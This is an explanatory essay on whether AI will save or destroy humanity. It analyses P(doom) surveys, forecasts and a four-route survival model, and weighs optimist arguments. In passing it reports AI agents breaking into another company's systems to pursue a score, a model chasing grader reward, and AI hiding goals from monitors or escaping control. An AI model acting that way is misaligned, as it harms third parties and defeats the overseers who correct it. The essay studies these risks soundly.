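# Is AI more likely to save the world or destroy it? The case for optimism from human survival and cooperation

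## What it would mean for AI to save or destroy the world

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once needed human thought, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. A handful of companies, called frontier developers, build the most capable systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People worried about where such machines might lead before any existed. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would one day rule the world, and in 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, expected thinking machines to take control at some stage. In May 2023 hundreds of AI experts signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

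A common argument for optimism about AI is that humans want to live, so once the danger is plain they will act together to hold the technology back. We call this the survival argument. To judge it, we need to be clear about what "save" and "destroy" mean, because people who disagree about whether AI will destroy the world often have different events in mind.

### Five ways it could turn out

Extinction is the simplest case and means that no living humans remain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses this strict definition, so even a small surviving population would not count as extinction. The paper separately considers the irreversible collapse of civilisation, in which some people survive but can never restore what they lost.

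Disempowerment is a state in which people are alive but no longer decide what happens to them, and it can come about without a prior disaster. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes one route in which an AI system cooperates for a while and then suddenly takes over, and another in which people gradually cede control as AI systems replace them in the economy, politics and social life. People disagree about how bad disempowerment would be. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) counts humanity as not having survived if AI systems dominate so completely that people can no longer make meaningful choices, but not if AI systems hold political power and leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Under the usual definition of an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's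 power to shape its future), even the world with private freedom would be a catastrophe if AI systems held power permanently.

A lasting tyranny would leave only a few humans in charge. Ordinary regimes can lose their supporters or be outdone by rival states. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how advanced AI could remove both threats, since AI supporters might stay loyal permanently and a single world government would have no competitors. Cappelen and colleagues leave lasting tyranny aside, but it is central to what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, the view that whoever first builds a sufficiently advanced AI can easily neutralise every opponent and then keep their position. Whether permanent tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe is a judgement call, since some humans would still be shaping the future.

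Another possibility is a mixed world much like the present one, still with states, firms and consumers. AI systems take over some or most of the tasks people now do, faster and more cheaply, and bring economic growth along with unemployment, concentrated wealth and manipulation. Optimists and pessimists both hold versions of this view, which Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine.

The last outcome is a great gain in health and wealth. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis with guidance from more than 100 experts, that people already use AI to good effect in healthcare, scientific research and education, though very unevenly across the world. "Saving the world" can mean greatly extending such benefits. More narrowly, it can mean that AI prevents a pandemic or a war that would otherwise have destroyed humanity. Cappelen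 and colleagues mention this possibility in passing, observing that sophisticated AI might raise the chance of destruction by AI while lowering the chance from other causes.

### Why "probably not destroyed" does not mean "probably saved"

With five possible outcomes, a chance below 50% for the worst one doesn't determine how likely the best one is. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives extinction 10%, disempowerment 15%, lasting tyranny 5%, a mixed world 50% and great gains 20%. If the first three count as destroying the world, this person thinks AI is unlikely to destroy it (30%), but more likely to destroy it than to save it (20%). They consider a mixed world, in which AI does neither, the most likely outcome.

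Humanity could survive without being saved by AI. Cappelen and colleagues describe four routes to survival. Science may hit a barrier that prevents extremely powerful AI, or humanity may ban the research. If powerful systems do arrive, their goals may leave people unharmed, or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Under the barrier or the ban, people would live on without any cures and wealth that only the most powerful systems could have delivered. Someone who is confident mainly because they expect a technical barrier is therefore forecasting this mixed world.

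The time span matters just as much. Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity survives the next few thousand years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, who sees a "reasonable chance" of a world in which, within six months, a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. The article calls such a near date an outlier. Both concern AI risk, but the time spans are so different that they are barely comparable. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.1% in every year, it would come to about 1% over ten years, nearly 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. A constant yearly chance is a crude assumption, since the danger might be concentrated in a few years and then fall, but it shows how "we will be fine" can be likely over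 a decade and unlikely over a millennium. AI could also cure diseases in the 2030s and disempower people in the 2060s, in which case "save" and "destroy" would each have been the right answer for a time.

The outcome also depends on what people do, so a forecast about AI, unlike one about an eclipse, can affect what it predicts. A frightening forecast might lead people to prevent the catastrophe, and a soothing one might lead them to relax. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks superintelligence could arrive as early as 2027, but later if companies or governments jointly slow the work. When someone gives a P(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, it helps to know whether they assume that governments will step in or think the estimate holds even if nobody does. Cappelen and colleagues point out that the probability of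 doom given a particular strategy may be more useful for choosing a policy.

### What AI can do now, and what it might become

At the end of 2026 the strongest AI systems outdo top experts at some tasks and are oddly poor at others. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, after about six weeks of work with the company's model Claude. Two organisations reviewed the proof's computer code and were confident it is correct, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, open only to approved security customers, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and that a Google DeepMind robotics model sorted parts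 on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Success is easy to check in all of these tasks. The systems are weaker at tasks that require judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. When the models had to design new evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that in real research work AI manages far shorter tasks than the benchmark charts suggest.

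A superintelligence would go well beyond this, far exceeding the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. No developer has shown one. The usual account of how it might arrive quickly is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which help still more with the next ones. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965 and called the result an intelligence explosion. AI might also be dangerous without superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues raise the case of millions of AI systems with only human-level ability that run large parts of the economy and control weapons.

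There is now some evidence on the self-improvement loop, though it is hard to interpret. METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and found that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's own use of AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Human researchers still direct the work. Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mother Jones reports that OpenAI published richer data the same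 month and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that progress up to 2030 might plausibly stall, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. The later figures make acceleration more plausible but do not rule out the other two outcomes.

### Alignment, control and the trouble with acting together

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what people intend, which is separate from making it capable. Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's model Astra 6.2 solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. He suspects that it pursues whatever an automatic grader will reward. One reviewer's impression of one product is weak evidence, but there is a more serious example. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's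 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Mother Jones treats the attack as the prominent example of models putting a good score ahead of their designers' wishes. When a weak system has such a mismatch, the result is a nuisance or a crime that people can clean up after, but the fear is that the same mismatch will occur in a system nobody can overrule.

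That condition is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems they depend on, whether the systems seized control or people handed it over. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition from the 2026 safety report, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Those are very different outcomes, because people could still recover from a costly loss. The paper adds that even an irreversible loss need not end in extinction, and that outcomes would vary in severity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, finds growing evidence of abilities that could undermine control but judges current systems still too weak to cause its loss. Commentators have since been debating, under the label "Handoverism", whether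 anyone who builds very powerful AI can avoid handing power to it. Zvi follows this debate in *AI #196*.

Some developers keep building AI because they do not believe the danger is so large. Even those who do believe it may continue because they face a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all held back, but each gains by continuing. For example, two companies might both prefer that neither build a risky system. Each can take the whole market by continuing if its rival stops, and would lose its place by stopping if its rival continues. Each therefore has a reason to continue whatever its rival does, so the bad result can follow even if neither is reckless or ill-informed. Cappelen and colleagues argue that a worldwide ban on more powerful AI faces this difficulty, because it needs everyone's agreement while each party has an interest in the benefits of going ahead.

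### The hopeful reasoning as a chain

Some researchers who take extinction seriously share a version of this hope. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) catalogues ways AI could lead to the killing of most or all humans, but says that solutions "abound, if present-day humans are sufficiently attentive and mutually cooperative". The hope depends heavily on that condition. The survival argument has five steps.

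1. People see the danger. They also have to see it early enough, and agree on it widely enough, for the knowledge to be of use.
2. People want to live. Strictly, they have to want it more than whatever they would gain by pressing on, and that includes people who expect the gains for themselves and the risk to fall on everyone.
3. They act together. Rival companies and rival states find a way round the collective action problem.
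4. Institutions limit what developers build and release. Treaties and laws are the obvious means. Professional licensing is another: only people admitted by a professional body may do certain work, and they may lose that right for misconduct. So is the ethics board, a group inside or outside a company that reviews projects and may advise against them or block them.
5. People stay in control. The limits go on working as the systems grow stronger, and someone can still correct, stop or replace a system that goes wrong.

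The argument needs all five links to hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all five would hold about a third of the time. Humanity could still survive if a link failed. Cappelen and colleagues describe four routes to survival, any one of which is enough, and the survival argument covers only the ones that depend on human restraint. AI might stall for technical reasons, or turn out to have harmless goals, even if people had coordinated on nothing.

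Critics reply that treaties, licences and ethics boards restrain AI only while people have the power to enforce them. People are handing that power to systems that may become more capable than they are, so they could lose the means to protect themselves even if they want to survive as much as ever.

The section on whether people's wish to live will lead them to restrain AI tests links 1 to 3, from seeing the danger to acting together against it. Game theory and laboratory experiments, which examine when rivals hold back, bear only on link 3. The history of earlier shared dangers tests links 1, 3 and 4, since people had to notice those dangers, agree and then build something that worked. The sections on what companies and governments have done since the warnings about AI began, and on licences and ethics boards, return to link 4. The section on whether people will give up control to more powerful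 systems covers link 5. Three earlier sections are not about these links. They cover the probabilities people give for the overall outcome, the case that AI will do far more good than harm, and the case that it will neither save nor destroy the world. Either case could be correct even if every link failed.

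## What probabilities people give, and how such numbers are built

Published figures for P(doom) come from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting projects, and individuals who name a number in an interview or a post. They are all judgements, because nobody can count past worlds that built superintelligence the way an insurer counts past car crashes. A figure of "10%" therefore only expresses how strongly someone expects an event. The answer also depends a good deal on how the question describes the event.

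### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest-running series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports predictions collected in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. They were about 15% of the 18,459 people invited at working email addresses. To see how much wording mattered, the researchers gave randomly chosen groups different versions of many questions.

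In one version of the question, 1,321 people estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers. A second group, asked only about the next 100 years, gave the same median and a slightly lower mean of 14.4%. A third group, asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, gave a higher median of 10%. That is odd, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause these outcomes, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Nobody contradicted themselves, since different people answered each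 version. But the groups were large and random, so the most likely explanation is that naming a mechanism makes a disaster easier to imagine.

The same researchers were more optimistic in another part of the survey, where they supposed that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. In the 2,704 responses summarised in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, they gave an average of 23% to "extremely good" and 9% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 9% is well below the 16.2% from the direct question, even though this question assumed such machines exist. Perhaps people give a disaster a lower probability when they must fit four other outcomes into the same 100%, or perhaps many of them did not think of disempowerment as "extremely bad".

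Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but many optimists and pessimists also saw the opposite extreme as a real possibility. Of the optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

AI Impacts sent out the next round in December 2024 but published the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, only in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio describes the design in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (about 10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents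 gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median rose from 5% to 10% in little more than a year, but most of that jump may come from rounding. People tend to answer 5% or 10% and seldom 7%, so the median stays at 5% while slightly under half of them say 10% or more, and moves to 10% once slightly over half do. The mean rose by only about two points. Researchers seem to have become somewhat more worried, which fits a longer trend. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found a median of 2% for an "extremely bad" outcome in a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, and by 2023 the median was 5%.

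The obvious weakness is that nine in ten people invited in 2024 did not answer. If their answers would have averaged 5%, the mean for everyone invited would be about 6%, not 18%. There is some reason to doubt that respondents and nonrespondents differed that much. The invitation described a survey about progress in AI, so people worried about extinction had no special reason to open it, and Grace and colleagues found that most groups they could compare had responded at similar rates in 2023. Still, similar response rates by country or career stage can't rule out a difference in opinion. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led critics to underrate the method. Portfolio adds that frontier developers now publish less in the six venues, so their staff are probably underrepresented. The answers also predate developments in 2025 and 2026.

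A researcher can give extinction a 10% probability and mainly worry about something else. In the 2024 round, 83% of respondents said AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. When asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open question.

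The publication Cybernews ran a more recent but much smaller survey of 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 48.5% expected AI to have a fairly good or very good long-run effect on humanity, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. These are shares of respondents, so the 9.7% does not mean a 9.7% chance of disaster. With so few respondents, a figure near 50% could easily be off by ten points even if Cybernews had picked them at random.

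### Experts against practised forecasters

People who understand AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute compares experts with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on earlier questions about subjects such as politics and economics. In its 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly converged. In late spring 2026, the institute asked again about AI killing a tenth of humanity, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. Bloomberg concluded that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, but that it probably won't, though the odds remain worryingly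 high.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a three-round study of 272 experts from late 2025, sets a far lower bar for catastrophe. A million deaths would count, and so would a $100 billion financial loss with no deaths. The experts thought that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if everyone carries on as usual. When they assumed that people take practical precautions, the number of risks above 10% fell to five.

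Even the organisers of a survey can misstate what a percentage refers to. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected a report on its expert panel after a reader spotted an error, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. The report had presented 23% as the probability of a rapid-progress scenario, but the experts had estimated what share of the panel would say, by 2030, that events most closely matched that scenario. The two can differ, because an expert who is sure that progress will be slow might still expect a quarter of the panel to disagree.

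### The public, and one evening at Harvard

The general public is more fearful than most researchers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports on an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. In that poll, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely that AI would advance beyond human control. YouGov did not ask for a number, and "somewhat likely" could mean 20% to one person and 60% to another. Among respondents who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited by Portfolio, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years.

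Such views can shift within an hour or so. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then spent 35 minutes asking him questions and raising counterarguments, before the audience asked their own. Kestin and Soares gave the audience the same survey before and after. They used the 2023 extinction question, but told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention" and had them choose one of seven ranges instead of giving their own number.

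About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys in a way that allowed matching. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as the midpoints, 50% and 70%. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. Newcomers moved most, with nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raising their estimate and none lowering it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it, but ten people are too few to conclude anything from.

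This audience was unusual. They had chosen to attend an evening talk with a frightening title, and before Soares spoke, their median estimate was already ten times that of the 2023 researchers. The instruction to assume unimpeded companies probably raised the answers too, since it rules out the restraint many optimists rely on. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The study is decent evidence that newcomers' estimates change easily when someone argues well. It provides very little evidence about what the public believes, or whether the new estimates were better than the old ones.

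### What individuals have said

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly backed him. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger's post: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade. The summary at the top of the article changes this to "this decade", which moves the deadline from 2036 to the end of 2029.

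*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two of the higher estimates that followed, from Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams. The table lists them with older statements by three of the best-known people in the field.

| Person | Estimate | Event | Time span or condition, where given | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | AI kills all humans | within the next decade | September 2026 |
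| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | human extinction | – | 2026 |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% (as reported) | human extinction | within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | – | September 2025 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | above 50% on his own view, 10–20% all things considered | existential catastrophe | – | June 2024 |
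| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | – | April 2024 |

The highest of these numbers is at least 7,000 times the lowest, partly because people were answering different questions. Amodei's "really, really badly" could include outcomes well short of extinction. Williams assumes that nobody regulates or slows down. Someone who agreed with him but put the chance of that at one in seven could give 10% overall. In an October post, Irving made his 50% conditional on someone building superintelligence. Even one person's estimate can change a lot with the definition of the outcome. In 2023, Paul Christiano put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, and the chance of extinction at about 20%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that by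 September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", though he gave no percentage.

The people whose estimates make the news are not a representative sample either. Irving's figure comes from a series of video interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who also appears in the series, gives a figure of at least 10%, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits it found people through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented. Some viewers suspect that laboratory staff exaggerate the danger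 to make their products seem powerful. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

### Do the numbers mean anything?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, long-standing critics of exaggerated claims about AI, objected in September 2026 that the people who make such forecasts have no special knowledge, because building language models does not teach anyone how governments will react to a crisis or how a conflict between people and machines would end. Grace and colleagues partly agree. They write that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that nobody should take the predictions as a reliable guide to the truth.

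The surveys give critics some support. In 2023 the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they are 69 years apart. If experts are this inconsistent about their own technology, it's hard to put much trust in their numbers for extinction. They also can't improve these forecasts much through practice. A weather forecaster learns from thousands of wet and dry days, but someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 will get only one result, and nobody will be alive to check the forecast if extinction happens.

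The estimates are also less independent than they look. Hinton's own view is that the risk is more than 50%, but he lowers his estimate to 10–20% after considering what other people think. Anyone who then cites his 10–20% to support their own estimate is partly counting the same opinions twice. Language models are an extreme case. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers, and the title gives the result. The models learned from human writing, in which that figure appears very often, so their agreement is hardly new evidence about the risk.

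The best reply is that the objection applies to low numbers as much as to high ones. If nobody has special knowledge, nobody can justify LeCun's 0.01%, and a government that does nothing is also acting on a probability, even if it never states one. People routinely have to act on chances they can't measure, such as when they decide how much to spend on fighting a new disease. Forecasting skill can also be partly tested. The Forecasting Research Institute has its panel make many short-range predictions about AI and scores them over time, so it can at least learn who understands the technology better.

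That reply seems right, but it doesn't make the exact figures reliable. The difference between 10% and 18% means very little when a change of wording can double the median. Superforecasters, the group with the best measured record, also gave much lower numbers than the AI experts in 2022, though they had earned that record on questions that resolve within months or a few years. The figures support only the modest claim that a large share of the people who know the technology can't rule out a catastrophe, and most of them don't expect one. Learning more requires looking at how people arrive at their estimates.

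### Four ways to survive, multiplied

Cappelen and colleagues offer a way to build such numbers from the previous section's four ways to survive. Each way has its own difficulty, and they ask how likely each is to fail.

- **AI stops improving.** The scientific barrier would have to last for all of the few thousand years that Cappelen and colleagues consider.
- **Humanity bans it.** The ban would have to hold just as long, and somebody would have to draw a line between permitted and forbidden systems. An AI accident might persuade people to agree, but small accidents may not frighten anyone enough, and very large ones are less likely to happen.
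- **Its goals are safe.** AI systems need not love us for this. It would be enough if they cared only about, say, abstruse mathematics. But they would still compete with people for energy and materials, and might resist attempts to control them. Cappelen and colleagues add that companies have no use for a machine that ignores its customers, so they would go on to build others that don't.
- **People detect and disable dangerous systems.** Every safeguard has a weak point, such as an inspector who misses something or an off switch that jams. Small risks add up over centuries, and each new ability may outrun the old safeguards for a while.

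Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four coins, where a single head saves everyone and the next toss happens only after a tail. The coins may be biased. To get the chance of four tails, multiply the chance of tails on the first coin by the chance of tails on the second given that the first came up tails, and so on:

P(doom) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails, given that 1 failed) × P(3 fails, given that 1 and 2 failed) × P(4 fails, given that 1, 2 and 3 failed)

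If each way has the same chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the result is that chance to the fourth power.

| Chance that each way fails | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 6.25% |
| 0.7 | 24% |
| 0.9 | 66% |

Someone who considers safe goals the most promising might instead give the four ways a 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% chance of succeeding, in the order listed. The chance that all four fail is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%.

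Moderate disagreements about each step can add up to a very large disagreement about the total. The chance of destruction is 6,561 times higher in the last row of the table than in the first. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a gap in the chance of *survival*, which differs only about threefold (99.99% against 34%). They also give the wrong range for a hesitant pessimist, who thinks each way of surviving has between a 5% and a 25% chance of success. The chance of doom is then 32% to 81%, not 24% to 81%.

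The calculation can also be run backwards from the estimates above. A P(doom) of 10%, the researchers' median in 2024, corresponds to four ways to survive that each fail about 56% of the time. Irving's 50% corresponds to 84% each, and LeCun's 0.01% to 10% each. The comparison is loose, since these people had other definitions and time spans in mind. But if these are the only four ways to survive, someone who shares LeCun's estimate has to believe that each is about 90% reliable even after the others have failed, which Cappelen and colleagues consider unreasonably confident.

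Cappelen and colleagues think the risk is at least 5%. If there is an 80% chance that AI either stalls or gets banned, extremely powerful systems arrive with a probability of 20%. To keep doom below 5%, safe goals and detection together must then work more than 75% of the time in that remaining case. Many people would hesitate to promise that. The argument splits one guess into smaller ones, but they are still guesses, since nobody has measured the 80% or the 75%. The result also depends on how many ways to survive are listed. Adding a fifth that works half the time would lower the 6.25% in the table to about 3%. Cappelen and colleagues allow for "other survival stories" but don't do that calculation.

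### When one cause defeats several safeguards

The easiest mistake with this method is to forget that each probability must assume the earlier ways of surviving have failed. One cause can defeat several ways at once. An AI system that is very good at deception might hide its bad goals during training and then hide its plans from the people who monitor it. Very fast improvement in AI would leave too little time for a treaty, alignment research or better monitoring. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge some overlap of this kind, since AI systems in conflict with people have unsafe goals and are also harder to oversee.

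A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose we think it equally likely that we live in an easy world, where each of the four ways fails 10% of the time, or a hard world, where each fails 90% of the time. Overall, each way fails half the time, and multiplying 0.5 four times gives a 6.25% chance that all four fail. But all four fail 66% of the time in the hard world and almost never in the easy one, so the correct answer is the average of the two, 33%, which is more than five times as high.

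The conditional method gives the same 33% when it is done properly. The first way fails with a probability of 0.5. Its failure makes it likely that we are in the hard world, so the chance that the second fails rises to 0.82. The third and fourth then fail with probabilities of about 0.89 and 0.90, and multiplying the four numbers gives 33%. The formula is sound, but people who use it must imagine the earlier failures vividly enough to revise their estimates for the later steps, which is hard.

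The success of one safeguard can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety device that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because this monitoring works, there is no disaster of the kind that might have led to a ban, and research continues. Ten years later, a stronger system gets past the same device and destroys humanity.

People who place their hopes in human restraint need it to work in the hard world. If a ban failed only 10% of the time in both worlds, and the other three ways stayed as they were, the chance of doom would fall from 33% to under 4%. If the ban became reliable only in the easy world, where doom was already unlikely, the chance would stay at 33%.

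## The case that AI will do far more good than harm

P(doom) measures the risk of building AI but leaves out the benefits. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone may still want to build it if the outcomes in the other 90% look good enough, just as patients agree to dangerous operations. These optimists expect enormous gains from AI, above all in medicine, and they count every year without those gains as a loss.

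### More intelligence, more of everything

The investor Marc Andreessen made a bold version of this case in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that his venture capital firm a16z published in 2023. He writes that intelligent people do better at almost everything, from schoolwork to health to settling conflicts, and that human intelligence gave us science, medicine and the rest of modern life. He argues that AI adds to that intelligence, so it should improve everything that intelligence has improved before. Andreessen therefore calls developing AI a moral obligation. He also dismisses worries about jobs, arguing that if machines make goods cheaper, people will have money left over for other things, which somebody has to produce.

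Andreessen also claims that intelligence has raised living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years, which looks far too high. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) puts American living standards at about 50 times those of the poorest countries, where people live not much better than most people did throughout history. A 50-fold gain is still enormous, so Andreessen's argument holds even with the lower figure.

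Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, often talks about the dangers of AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he explains that he does so because he sees the risks as the only thing standing between us and a fundamentally positive future. His main prediction is that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. According to McCarty's summary in *Levers for Biological Progress*, that would include ways to prevent and treat nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and an end to most cancers.

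Amodei argues that biology is short of intelligence because a tiny number of researchers make most of the big discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, so skill must matter a good deal. Lockwood quotes this passage in his notes on the essay and finds it compelling. But experiments on animals and patients take time however clever their designer is, and Amodei himself doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year.

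Both men have money at stake, since Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies and Amodei runs one. Their later writings diverge. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, treats Amodei's essay as a warning about imminent risks. By September, Amodei was calling on the industry to slow down.

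### The argument from past technology

Andreessen points out that people panicked about electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet, and that new technologies have often done enormous good even when they also did harm. He admits that a panic can start from a legitimate concern. But he sees AI as a machine that people own and control, and he thinks it won't come alive and decide to kill us any more than a toaster will.

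Unlike toasters, however, AI agents can break into other people's computers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 against their designers' wishes, and it mattered little to Hugging Face whether the software wanted anything in the way an animal does. Cars and radios never carried out long tasks by themselves, so we can't judge from their record how well people will control machines that do.

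Control may not be the main problem. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that the danger lies in how much power a technology gives, whoever is using it. A dictator could do terrible damage with a perfectly obedient superintelligence, and so could a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that tried to obtain weapons to kill nearly everyone. Nielsen fears that researchers will one day discover a cheap and simple way for a few people to cause a catastrophe, and that AI will make this happen sooner. Such a discovery might look impossible beforehand. A few decades before Hiroshima, almost nobody suspected that two pieces of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city.

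Nielsen agrees that people have so far dealt surprisingly well with the problems technology creates. If superintelligence did not seem to be coming, he would probably leave the worry to later generations. The good record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it.

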